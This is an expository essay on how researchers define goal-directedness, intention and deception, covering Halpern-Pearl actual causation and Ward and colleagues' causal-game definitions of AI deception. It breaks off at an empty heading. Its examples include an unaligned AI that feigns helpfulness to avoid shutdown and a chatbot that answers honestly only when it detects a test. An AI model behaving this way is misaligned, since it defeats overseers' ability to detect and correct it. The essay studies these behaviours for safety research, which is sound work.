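Even a rule that anyone can follow may give an answer that depends on how they set up the problem. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, because a score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. Measures based on behaviour depend on what the model assumes about goals and agents, while measures based on a system's internal states depend on what those states mean. Both also assume that someone can list the possible goals. For example,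 *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which a researcher can use only after choosing the utility functions or variables to test. This dependence need not make a measure useless. Temperature readings also depend on a choice of scale, but physicists know how to convert one scale into another. Two researchers who model the same robot with different variables usually have no such conversion.

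### Intuitions as data

Researchers usually defend a definition by showing that it handles familiar examples correctly and has the properties they want. MacDermott and colleagues, for example, proved that MEG has several desirable properties and tested it in small-scale experiments. In 2021 the alignment researchers Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman tried to make this checking more systematic. They reviewed what philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers had written about goal-directedness and extracted five tests for any proposed definition.

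| Topic | What the definition should do |
|---|---|
| Goals | Exclude some utility functions, so that not every behaviour has a goal |
| Explanation | Explain systems by their goals, and predict better than a mechanical account the more goal-directed they are |
| Generalisation | Give higher scores to systems that adapt when their environment changes |
| Far-sightedness | Give higher scores to systems that consider longer timescales |
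| Competence | Require only a minimal ability to reach the goal, but reward efficiency in pursuing it |

The last test is based on the intuition that a bad chess player is trying to win just as much as a good one. Shimi and his collaborators did not endorse all the intuitions behind the tests, but they wanted anyone who rejected one to have to say why.

The project drew on Kosoy's suggestion that intuitions do for philosophy what experimental data do for science. On this view, a theory should agree with most intuitions in simple and obvious cases, though it may override a few if it has good support elsewhere. This resembles Carnap's similarity criterion. The philosopher David Lewis, by contrast, said that intuitions "are simply opinions", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on intuition. If Lewis is right, showing that a definition of goal-directedness fits our intuitions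 shows only that it agrees with opinions we already held.

Intuitions about machines are also unreliable because people tend to overestimate how much of a mind machines have. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. Users quickly became attached to it, which astonished Weizenbaum. Matching those users' intuitions about what ELIZA wanted would have made a definition worse.

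When instruments give conflicting readings, experimenters can often find out why and repair one of them. Conflicting intuitions are harder to resolve. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was willing to take the "intentional stance" even towards a thermostat, predicting what it will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. Other writers require a goal-directed system to search internally through possible plans, which a thermostat does not do, so no definition can satisfy both groups. Writers also disagree about far-sightedness, which only alignment researchers treat as essential. Neuroscientists call a rat's behaviour goal-directed if the rat stops pressing a lever once the food it delivers loses its value, even if the food used to arrive immediately.

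### Starting from the danger

Alignment researchers probably care about far-sightedness because they worry about AI systems that pursue plans over months or years. That worry might therefore be a better starting point for a definition than intuitions about rats and thermostats. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the five tests, suggested looking for a definition under which the standard arguments for AI risk succeed. If no definition did that, he wrote, it would be even better, because the arguments would be wrong.

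Shimi had tried to define goal-directedness by finding the property that arguments about risk rely on, but gave up this approach. Steve Omohundro had argued that a system with almost any goal would try to improve itself, because a better system is more likely to reach the goal. Shimi found that this argument relied on goal-directed systems trying to get better at reaching their goals, which was the very intuition Shimi had wanted to make exact. Shimi therefore preferred to define goal-directedness from intuitions first, and then use the definition to test the arguments about risk.

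Richard Ngo, who had written an influential account of the risk from advanced AI, replied that this was "bad philosophy". Nobody has found a fundamental definition of tables or democracy, and he saw no reason to expect one of agency. He recommended treating agency as a loose cluster of traits, such as making long-term plans, and asking which of them make a system dangerous without making it much more capable. Developers could then try to train systems that lack those traits. He also thought definitions based on observed behaviour were insufficient, since a system might hide its goals while people were watching.

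Shimi conceded that the distinction between the two starting points seemed shaky, but still expected to find a core concept that researchers could adapt to particular uses. Kokotajlo still worried that testing definitions against intuitions might eliminate one that worked well in the arguments about risk. He would use intuitions to guide the search for a definition, but not to test it. Shimi agreed, so by the end they disagreed mostly about the order of work.

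Ngo's approach is closer to Carnap's, because it begins with what the concept is for. A definition can fit common intuitions and still be useless for the argument that made people want it. In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay by jbkjr (2021), Shah wrote that anyone who defines agency as whatever the intentional stance predicts well should conclude that "AI risk wasn't actually about agency".

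Starting from the risk also has a weakness. If we choose a definition of agency because it makes the argument for danger valid, the argument's validity is no longer evidence of anything. We still have to find out whether the systems people build are agents in that sense, and we can't do that without a rule for applying the definition.

Discussing a talk by Javier Gomez-Lavin, the alignment researcher Nora Ammann pointed to another way researchers lose the benefit of an exact definition. Gomez-Lavin studies how cognitive scientists use the term "working memory". He argued that they often include philosophically loaded ideas such as volition when they use the term in a paper's abstract and introduction, but measure something much narrower in their methods. He called such terms "dirty concepts". Ammann thought alignment research had many of them, including deception and agency. When a researcher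 calls an AI system an agent, the word may have its technical meaning in reinforcement learning, which is anything that chooses actions and receives rewards, or a meaning from biology or the philosophy of mind. Gomez-Lavin proposed keeping the words and cataloguing the definitions scientists actually use, so that readers can tell whether two papers about working memory measured the same thing.

### Old cases and new ones

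Suppose a researcher revises a definition of deception until it agrees with common judgement about ten stories. This agreement is weak evidence for the definition, because the researcher would have kept revising until the definition fit. A list of ten special cases would have agreed just as well. Machine learning researchers have the same problem when a system memorises its training examples, so they test it on examples they left out of training.

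To test a definition of deception this way, people who haven't seen it could write ten new stories and judge whether each involves deception. If the stories are independent, a definition that matches people's judgements nine times in ten has a 35 per cent chance of matching all ten. A definition that does no better than a coin toss has about a 0.1 per cent chance. Complete agreement would therefore be more than 350 times as likely with the first definition as with the second.

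This result would be much less impressive if the stories were easy. If the rule "every false statement is deceptive" also matches people's judgements nine times in ten, it too has a 35 per cent chance of a perfect score, and the test is no reason to prefer the elaborate definition. The most informative stories are the ones on which the two definitions disagree, such as a false statement made in good faith or a misleading selection of truths.

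If a definition matches our intuitions about particular cases, we have learned only that it is similar to the everyday concept. Zoologists were right to keep their concept of *piscis*, even though it would have failed this test by excluding whales, which people once counted as fish.

### Actual causation as a precedent

Philosophers and computer scientists have spent decades testing definitions of actual causation against stories. Actual causation is the relation between particular events, as when someone's years of heavy smoking caused his cancer, rather than the general relation between smoking and cancer. Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, which says that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test fails when there is a backup. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, her throw broke the bottle, even though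 Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, forty years of intense discussion have cast doubt on any simple analysis of this kind.

In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl offered a definition that uses causal models. Roughly, it lets us change some other variables before applying the but-for test. If Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have broken only if Suzy threw, so her throw counts as a cause. To stop the same reasoning from making Billy's throw a cause, they added variables recording whose rock hit the bottle and restricted the changes that the definition allows.

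Mark Hopkins and Pearl soon found a counterexample. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. The definition counted A's loading of the unfired gun as a cause of death, because it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. Halpern and Pearl published a stricter version in 2005. Others found counterexamples to that too, and Halpern tried to handle some of them by disregarding abnormal situations. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed the definition again so that other variables can be held only at the values they actually had. Suzy's throw still counts as a cause, because Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle, and if we hold that fixed and remove her throw, the bottle does not break.

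| Candidate cause | Intuitive answer | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loading the gun that nobody fired | No | Yes | No | No |
| Putting an antidote in coffee that nobody poisoned | No | Yes | Yes | Only jointly with the poisoner's restraint |
| The second ranch hand's vote | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The votes of the three ranch hands who lost | No | Yes | Yes | No |

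The last two rows come from an example by Clark Glymour and colleagues. Five people on a ranch vote on whether to stay around the campfire or go on a round-up. If the first two agree, they get their way. If the last four agree and the first does not, the first gets his way. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three for the campfire, so they all go on the round-up. If the second person had switched, the last four would have agreed, and the first would still have got the round-up. So the second vote is not a cause under the 2015 definition, though Halpern's intuition is that it was. He gets the intuitive answer by adding three variables that record which part of the rule decided the outcome. A critic could fairly ask whether that answer comes from the definition or from the modeller's choice of variables.

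Glymour and his colleagues objected to the whole method in 2010. They argued that researchers were generalising from a minute fraction of the possible cases. In the ranch example alone, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules for turning five yes-or-no votes into a decision, and each can face 32 combinations of votes. They also saw no reason to give philosophers' judgements about such cases any special authority, and noted that psychologists had done little to find out what other people would say. They thought a correct account of actual causation might exist, but that this method would not find it. Later work has not refuted them. Hitchcock (2021) lists fifteen works that try to refine Pearl's definitions within the same formalism, and says the list is incomplete.

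The 2015 version still has merits that do not depend on intuitions about stories. It is simpler than its predecessors, and it handles several old counterexamples with one change instead of a separate repair for each. Halpern also proved that it is easier to compute with. Given the right variables to hold fixed, a computer can quickly confirm that a single event meets the definition, whereas the earlier versions also require it to check what happens under many other combinations of settings. Halpern did not claim that the definition was right. He knew of no convincing way to argue that for any definition, and thought the best anyone could do was show that one was useful.

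### When independent definitions agree

For computability there was a much stronger argument, which *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) calls the convergence argument. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several replacements for the idea of an effective procedure, including Turing's machines. Alonzo Church used a notation in which all calculation consists of substituting expressions into one another, and Kurt Gödel used systems of equations that define functions step by step. The three definitions look very different, but mathematicians proved that they pick out exactly the same functions as computable.

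This is better evidence than a list of examples because the equivalence covers infinitely many cases that nobody had examined. It also could have failed, since definitions that merely reflected their inventors' habits would probably have differed in some cases. It does not quite prove that the shared concept is the everyday one, because several people can make the same mistake. Gödel was unconvinced by Church's proposal until he saw Turing's analysis of what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper.

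A failure to converge can also be informative. Feature attribution methods are meant to identify which parts of an input mattered to a model's prediction, such as which of a loan applicant's details led to a refusal. Bordt and colleagues point out that different methods give very different answers, and conclude that they cannot all be formalising the same intuitive concept. The disagreement over thermostats suggests that definitions of goal-directedness do not all formalise the same concept either. If so, researchers may need to separate two explicanda, as Carnap did with confirmation, before they argue about which formula is best.

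Bordt and colleagues describe another strong argument, derivation, in which someone lists the properties that any acceptable replacement must have and proves that only one formalism has them all. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox did this for degrees of belief, showing that any system of numbers that meets a few requirements must follow the rules of probability. Proving that a measure of goal-directedness has certain desirable properties is much easier, because many other measures might have them too. Even a proof of uniqueness is no more convincing than its requirements.

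Most everyday concepts may not allow an argument as good as Turing's. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* looks for a comparable argument that feasible computation is polynomial-time computation, and has difficulty finding one. There is some convergence, since the same problems are solvable in polynomial time on any reasonable computer design. The usual objection is that a program needing n^100 steps counts as polynomial but isn't feasible, though hardly any problem that people care about is known to need such a program. For linear programming, a standard method for allocating resources, the power of n in the best guaranteed running time fell from about 4 to below 2.5 over a few decades.

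People differ on what counts as feasible. Researchers who design algorithms for enormous data sets treat even reading the whole input as infeasible. Calculating Fibonacci numbers is infeasible under the polynomial definition, though most people would call it feasible because it takes only repeated addition. The number of steps needed just to write down the answer grows exponentially with the length of the input. To ask for the millionth Fibonacci number, we need to specify a number with only 20 binary digits, but the answer has about 694,000.

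Feasibility also has no natural cutoff, because if a computation of n steps is feasible, one of n + 1 steps seems feasible too. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* suggests that most intuitive concepts are like feasibility in this respect, and that formalising them means choosing one use of the word over others.

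## Deception and intention defined in causal games

A definition of deception that uses "intends" and "believes" cannot settle disputed cases without criteria for applying those words. To address this problem, Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli of Imperial College London defined an incentive to deceive in 2022 without using either word. In 2023 they instead defined both words by how an agent behaves, and would behave, in a structural causal game, then used them to define deception.

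### An incentive to deceive

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, explain their first definition with a shutdown game. An AI is either aligned with human preferences or not, with equal probability, and it knows which. It chooses whether to help humans. A human sees this choice but not whether the AI is aligned, and decides whether to shut it down. The AI gets 10 units of utility if it stays on and −10 if it doesn't. It also gets 1 for helping if it is aligned or not helping if it is unaligned, and −1 otherwise. The human gets 1 for shutting down an unaligned AI or leaving an aligned one on, and −1 otherwise.

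If the AI always acts according to its type, the human shuts it down exactly when it is unaligned, and the AI averages 1. If the AI always helps, the human learns nothing from its help and loses nothing by leaving it on. The AI then averages 10, while the human's average falls from 1 to 0. If the AI always helps and the human would shut it down only for refusing, neither can do better by changing policy alone, so these policies form a Nash equilibrium.

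The definition of an incentive to deceive has three steps:

1. A signaller S has an incentive to *influence* a target T's decision if S could have played some worse policy, and T's best response to it would always have led to a different decision.
2. S has an incentive to *signal* a fact to T if S has an incentive to influence T's decision, but would have none if T could observe the fact.
3. S has an incentive to *deceive* T about the fact if S has an incentive to signal it, and T acts differently from how T would act after observing it.

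The AI in the shutdown game meets all three conditions. If it had acted according to its type, it would sometimes have been shut down; a human who could see its type would ignore its behaviour; and that human would shut down the unaligned AIs that now survive.

The definition also covers cases with no motive to mislead. In one example, an AI knows whether a diamond is in a vault, and its designers reward it for reporting the diamond's position in coordinates too precise for a human to understand. The AI gains nothing from the human's confusion, but it still has an incentive to deceive under this definition because its best policy leaves the human unable to tell whether the diamond is there. Ward and colleagues thought this breadth was useful for safety guarantees. They also noted that many philosophers consider deception intentional, and they hoped to add intention to the definition later.

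### Three clauses

Ward (2022), in *Towards Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, presented an early version of the new definition at a workshop. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, then published it at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. They started from a philosophical account on which deceiving means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. In their version, S deceives T about a statement φ if:

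1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

The first clause excludes accidents. Suppose one submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield to another, but noise garbles the message and the second submarine goes the wrong way. The sender wanted to influence the receiver's course, but not in that direction. The third clause excludes honest mistakes. For example, a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99 per cent of the time may sincerely call it in when it was out.

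### Reading belief from behaviour

In the 2023 definition, an agent believes φ if it acts as it would if it knew φ was true, and would act differently if it knew φ was false. To check this, the modeller adds an arrow to the diagram so that the agent observes whether φ is true, then compares what the agent would do in each case with what it actually does. For example, the student who sees a rainy forecast takes her umbrella, as she would if she knew it was going to rain, but she would leave it at home if she knew it would stay dry. She therefore believes that it will rain. The second condition rules out irrelevant beliefs. The student also acts as she would if she knew the moon was full, but she doesn't count as believing this because she would do the same if she knew it wasn't.

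An engineer can use this to test whether the chatbot believes its claim to customers that a six-hour battery lasts ten hours. The engineer shows it the correct specification before it answers. If it switches to six hours, it believed the original claim, and if it still says ten, it did not. The result applies only to its answers, since its plans for recharging the batteries are a separate decision and may respond differently.

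Ward and colleagues preferred behavioural definitions partly to avoid the contentious question of whether AI systems have minds. Behavioural definitions are also more practical, because older logics of belief and intention usually treat intention as a primitive, as the formula for deception in the previous section did, and do not fit easily with systems that learn from data. A trained system's causal model is hard to inspect, but anyone with access to the system can change its situation and watch what it does.

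Other researchers have made similar choices. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) applies Dennett's intentional stance to the beliefs of language models. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, leaves intention out of its definition. Under that definition, a signal is deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour.

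Philosophers would call the behavioural notion acceptance and distinguish it from belief. Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is what matters when agents have reasons to influence each other's behaviour. But acceptance depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. Without a forecast, the student does best to leave her umbrella at home. If she is wearing an expensive suit, however, getting caught in the rain is worth −200 instead of 0. Leaving the umbrella then averages 10 units and taking it averages 35, so she takes it. She now acts as though she knew it would rain, and would act differently if she knew it would not. She therefore believes it will rain under the definition, even though she thinks it is more than twice as likely to stay dry.

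### Intention as willingness to do something else

The definition of intention builds on an idea in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would accept a different policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway. For example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intends to collect the money. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

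Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, made this idea more exact. Suppose an agent follows policy π. It intentionally causes a set of outcomes in a particular setting of the background variables if there is an alternative policy π′ in a chosen reference set, and a set of variables Y that includes those outcomes, such that:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y guaranteed

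"Guaranteed" means that in certain settings, which must include the one in question, each variable in Y is held at the value it would have had under π. Finally, no smaller set of variables or settings may satisfy the inequality.

The definition allows for several variables because people often have several reasons for acting. Suppose Alice's donation to charity costs her 10 units, and helping people, impressing her friends and getting a tax deduction are each worth 6. Donating is worth 18 − 10 = 8. If we guaranteed one of these benefits whether or not she donated, keeping her money would be worth only 6, so she would still donate. If we guaranteed two, keeping it would be worth 12, so she would not donate. Any two benefits therefore form a minimal set, and she intends all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, which she does not care about. Adding it to a pair of benefits makes the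 set larger than necessary, so she does not intend to get it.

The definition mentions settings because an agent may get what it wants by luck. In another example, a recommendation algorithm aims to keep users watching by showing them addictive videos. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which serves that aim even better. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires an intended outcome to be the best one possible, which implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. The 2024 definition reverses this, so the algorithm intends the watching that its videos cause but not the watching it could not have affected. The 2023 definition of deception used the older notion of intention.

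Ward and colleagues checked their definition against seven desiderata from Ashton (2021), *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*.

| Desideratum | Does the 2024 definition meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result | Yes |
| The result may be unlikely | Yes, any probability above zero will do |
| Foresight and causation depend on the agent's own view of the world | Yes |
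| Intent does not depend on success | Yes |
| An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means | Yes |
| An agent can indirectly intend side effects | No |
| Intending a future result requires commitment to the future actions | Yes, because the agent chooses a whole policy |

The exception matters in law because courts can treat almost certain deaths as intended. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance on the aircraft, for example, may not want the passengers to die. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton warned that a narrow definition can label unacceptable outcomes as unintended side effects. A company could use such a definition to excuse a chatbot that pursues sales and almost always misleads customers in the process. Ashton left the definitions in the earlier paper only partly formal because choosing one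 model of causation would narrow their use, and because Ashton thought the law should assume as little as possible about how an AI works.

The 2024 definition refers to the agent's own view of the world and its utility function, which observers rarely know. Ward and colleagues therefore added a behavioural version, under which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed. They tried this on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

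### The signalling game

A small war game illustrates all these definitions. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its type and chooses whether to defend its position or retreat. An attacker sees this choice but not the type, and decides whether to attack. The defender gets 2 units for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The attacker gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise.

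| Type | Action | Defender, if not attacked | Defender, if attacked | Attacker, if it holds back | Attacker, if it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Defend | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong | Retreat | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak | Defend | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weak | Retreat | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the attacker attacks only after a retreat. A strong defender then gets 3 by defending and 0 by retreating, and a weak one gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so both types do better to defend. The attacker therefore always sees a defence and learns nothing about the defender's type. Not attacking is right nine times in ten and earns the attacker 0.9 on average, while attacking would earn 0.1. Because the attacker never sees a retreat, its plan to attack after one doesn't lower its payoff. Neither side can gain by changing only its own policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

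To find out what the defender intends, we compare its policy with the alternatives, first against the attacker's actual policy and then with a guarantee that no attack will come.

| Defender's policy | Average against the attacker's policy | Average if no attack is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Always retreat | 0.1 | 2.1 |
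| Reversed: retreat if strong, defend if weak | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Honesty lowers the defender's utility by 0.1 units because the attacker attacks whenever the defender retreats. If the attacker were guaranteed not to attack, honesty would be the better policy. Judged against the honest policy, the defender therefore intends the attacker to hold back. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) makes this comparison explicit. The 2024 definition adds that the defender intends this only when it is weak. Guaranteeing no attack in the weak setting alone would raise the honest policy's utility to 3.0, while doing so in the strong setting alone would change nothing, because the attacker already leaves an honest strong defender alone.

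We can now apply the three clauses to a weak defender and the statement "the defender is strong".

1. The defender intends the attacker to hold back, as the table shows.
2. The attacker believes the statement, which is false. It holds back, as it would if it knew the defender was strong, and it would attack if it knew otherwise.
3. The defender does not believe the statement, because it defends whether or not the statement is true.

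The weak defender therefore deceives the attacker. This conclusion sounds right, but two of the steps leading to it do not match the everyday meaning of "believe". The defender defends whether it is strong or weak, so the definition implies that a strong defender does not believe it is strong, although it can see that it is. The attacker's false belief is odder still. In equilibrium, the attacker knows the defender's policy and correctly puts the chance that the defender is strong at 90 per cent. It makes the wrong choice one time in ten, as it expects to. It has a false belief only because the definition equates believing with acting as though certain. We might say instead that the defender keeps the attacker uninformed.

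The 2024 refinement changes the result in a second equilibrium of the same game, where the defender always retreats and the attacker attacks only if the defender defends. Under the 2023 definition, a weak defender still deceives, even though it retreats just as an honest weak defender would. Under the 2024 definition of intention, with honesty as the alternative, only a strong defender intends to prevent an attack. A weak defender therefore does not meet the first clause of the definition of deception, so it does not deceive the attacker.

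### What changed between the versions

The 2022 definition describes incentives at an equilibrium, while the 2023 definition describes what an agent does in a particular setting. They also give different results in several cases. The table shows the results of applying each definition as worded.

| Case | 2022: incentive to deceive? | 2023: deceives? |
|---|---|---|
| A weak defender defends its position | Yes | Yes |
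| An AI reports a diamond's position in unreadable coordinates | Yes | No |
| A submarine's honest signal gets garbled | Yes | No |
| An honest umpire makes a mistake | Yes | No |
| A seller gives a discount to a customer who wrongly expects rain | No | Yes |

The second, third and fourth rows clearly bring the definition closer to the everyday concept, but the last row moves it further away. Suppose a friend's faulty forecast has convinced the customer that it will rain, and she buys an umbrella only if she expects rain and gets a discount. The seller gives everyone a discount and never mentions the weather. He intends her to buy, since he would charge full price if the sale were certain. She has a false belief about rain, and he does not share it, because his behaviour does not depend on the weather. He therefore meets all three clauses, even though he only profited from a mistake that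 someone else caused.

The error arises because the first clause concerns the target's decision and does not require the signaller to have caused the false belief. The 2022 version avoided this error by requiring that the signaller would lose all influence if the target knew the truth. The discount fails that requirement because it would still affect sales on rainy days. But a seller who lied about the weather and also gave a discount would then have no incentive to deceive under the 2022 definition, because the discount would still work on customers who knew the truth. Ward and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate two such kinds of influence without modelling beliefs.

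### What the theorems add

Some of the theorems mainly confirm that the definitions have the intended properties. In the 2022 paper, one result is that nobody has an incentive to signal a fact to a target who already observes it. This is immediate, because the definition compares the game with one in which the target observes the fact, and here the two games are the same. Another is that in a two-player game with an incentive to signal, S has an incentive to deceive exactly when its policy is not truthful. A truthful policy is one that leads the target to act as though it had observed the fact, so this result is close to a restatement. The proof still takes some care, however, and the result fails with three players.

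Ward and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then, in the agent's own view of the world, its decision is an actual cause of the outcome in Halpern's sense. An agent therefore cannot intend something it believes it cannot affect, which was the first of Ashton's desiderata. The proof uses the requirement that no smaller set of settings will do, which they had added to stop lucky outcomes from counting as intended. The result is a useful check on the definition, although they had designed the definition to pass it.

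Three other results are more informative. The first, from 2022, is that if the signaller affects the target's utility only through the target's decision, no signaller policy is better for the target than a truthful one. In the war game, honesty would raise the attacker's average utility from 0.9 to 1. The result follows from the standard decision-theoretic principle that a free observation cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average, not from the definition of deception, which does not mention harm to the target. Under the other assumptions, a white lie can therefore be better for its target than the truth only if it affects the target in some way other than through the target's choices, for example by cheering them up.

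The second result is that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the diagram has a path of arrows from its decision to the outcome, and from there to its utility. Conversely, for any diagram with such a path, there are some probabilities and utilities under which the agent intends the outcome. The diagram alone can therefore show that an agent lacks an intention, but not that it has one. For example, no arrow runs from the human's guess about the diamond to the AI's utility, so the AI cannot intend that guess, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. The path requirement is almost obvious from the definition, but it lets a designer rule out an intention by removing a path, without knowing the numbers.

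Everitt and colleagues had already proved that the same paths determine when an agent can have an *instrumental control incentive*, an incentive to control something because it is useful for another goal. Ward and colleagues call the match a key result because it links intention to the instrumental goals that safety researchers worry about. A robot sent to fetch coffee would also intend to get the beans and to avoid being switched off on the way. The match connects intention with an established theory, but it is weaker than the one between Turing's and Church's definitions of computability, because intentions and instrumental control incentives share a condition on diagrams but can still differ in a particular case. An incentive to control a variable exists if control would benefit an optimal agent, whereas an intention explains why an agent chose its policy.

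The third result, which comes closest to a discovery, is that the behavioural and subjective definitions of intention agree for any agent that satisfies two conditions. The agent must choose an optimal policy after every possible intervention, and it must depart from the alternative policy only when it gains something by doing so. If such an agent changes its policy once an outcome is guaranteed, the new policy must be at least as good as the old one, which is what the subjective definition requires. An observer could therefore learn what the agent intends without knowing its utility function. However, no existing language model is optimal after every intervention. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough for the theorem to apply approximately, but the theorem covers only agents that meet both conditions exactly.

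On the first of the four tests, the definitions yield a few results that were not built into them, though the proofs are short. They do better on the second because they connect intention and deception with decision theory, actual causation and the theory of incentives, and each connection supports an inference that the everyday words do not.

### Where the vagueness goes

Critics have argued that behaviour cannot reveal deception. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to say it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to say it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it says that it will trade and will not admit it, which looks deceptive, though nothing in the system selects that answer for its effect. This is a good objection to judging single outputs. The definitions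 by Ward and colleagues avoid it because they treat what a system would do in other circumstances as part of its behaviour. The coins would fall the same way whatever outcome we guaranteed, so the system intends nothing and does not count as deceptive.

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann (2026) argues that skilled deception may be indistinguishable from honesty in a system's behaviour, and so proposes to define deception by internal states that play the roles of belief and desire. For example, a chatbot that recognised the engineer's corrected battery specification as a test could answer honestly just that once. Ward and colleagues conceded that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

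Even with perfect knowledge of behaviour, the modeller would still have to make some choices, such as which reference policy to use. In the war game, the result of the deception check by Sahbane and colleagues depends on this choice. The weak defender counts as deceiving if the reference is the honest policy, but not if the reference is to always retreat, because retreating would earn it only 2.1 even if it were guaranteed not to be attacked, less than the 2.9 it earns by defending.

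Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that the choice of which alternatives to compare an action with need not be arbitrary, and suggest including the option society regards as moral. In one of their examples, a man can save two people and ruin his new shoes, save one person and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing, and he saves one. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he intended only to save a life. If we also compare it with saving two, he intended to protect his shoes as well. The second description seems fairer, but we reached it by first deciding what he ought to have considered.

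The choice of variables matters just as much. In a version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it hits one man and stops before it can kill five others. The person who diverted the trolley intended the collision but not the man's death if the model has a separate variable for each, and intended both if one variable covers the two.

An even smaller change reverses the verdict about a student who studies for an exam. Good grades and the job they lead to are worth 10 each, and studying reduces her utility by 1, so she gets 19. If the grades were guaranteed, she would also get the job and have 20 without studying. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth just 10. The grades therefore form a minimal set by themselves, and she does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reverse this verdict by adding a variable for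 her sense of accomplishment. In the 2024 framework, it is enough to split her utility node into separate nodes for the grades, the job and studying, without changing any payoff. Not studying is then worth 20 if both the job and the 10 units from the grades are guaranteed. Neither guarantee is sufficient alone, so she now does intend to get the job.

The behavioural version of intention needs no reference policy, but the experimenter still has to decide what counts as a change of policy and how to guarantee an outcome without changing anything else. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, it did. When the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence may have done more than guarantee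 the outcome. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have helped GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

The definitions therefore move much of the vagueness of "deceives" into the choice of model. This is still an improvement, because two people who disagree about the weak defender can now discover that one is comparing it with an honest defender and the other with one that always retreats. In the war game, the honest policy is obvious. But when a chatbot has to choose among several incomplete answers, people who disagree about whether it deceived a customer will probably also disagree about what an honest answer would have been.

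## Deception definitions in experiments

Only experiments can show whether the causal definition of deception gives a usable procedure for new cases, and whether it predicts behaviour better than a simpler measure. In an early experiment in 2023, Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks a policy for deception, and compared two ways of training an agent to be honest.

The program takes the signaller's policy, a reference policy, the target's policy and a statement. For every setting of the background variables, it checks whether the signaller intends the target's decision, whether either player believes the statement, and whether the statement is true. If all three clauses of the definition hold in at least one setting, the policy counts as deceptive. The war game, in which a weak defender may bluff an attacker, has only two settings to check.

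One of the training methods, shielding, uses this program as a filter. The agent starts with a policy that the researchers know to be safe. When the agent finds a more rewarding policy, the program compares the two, and the agent switches only if the new policy passes.

### Path-specific objectives

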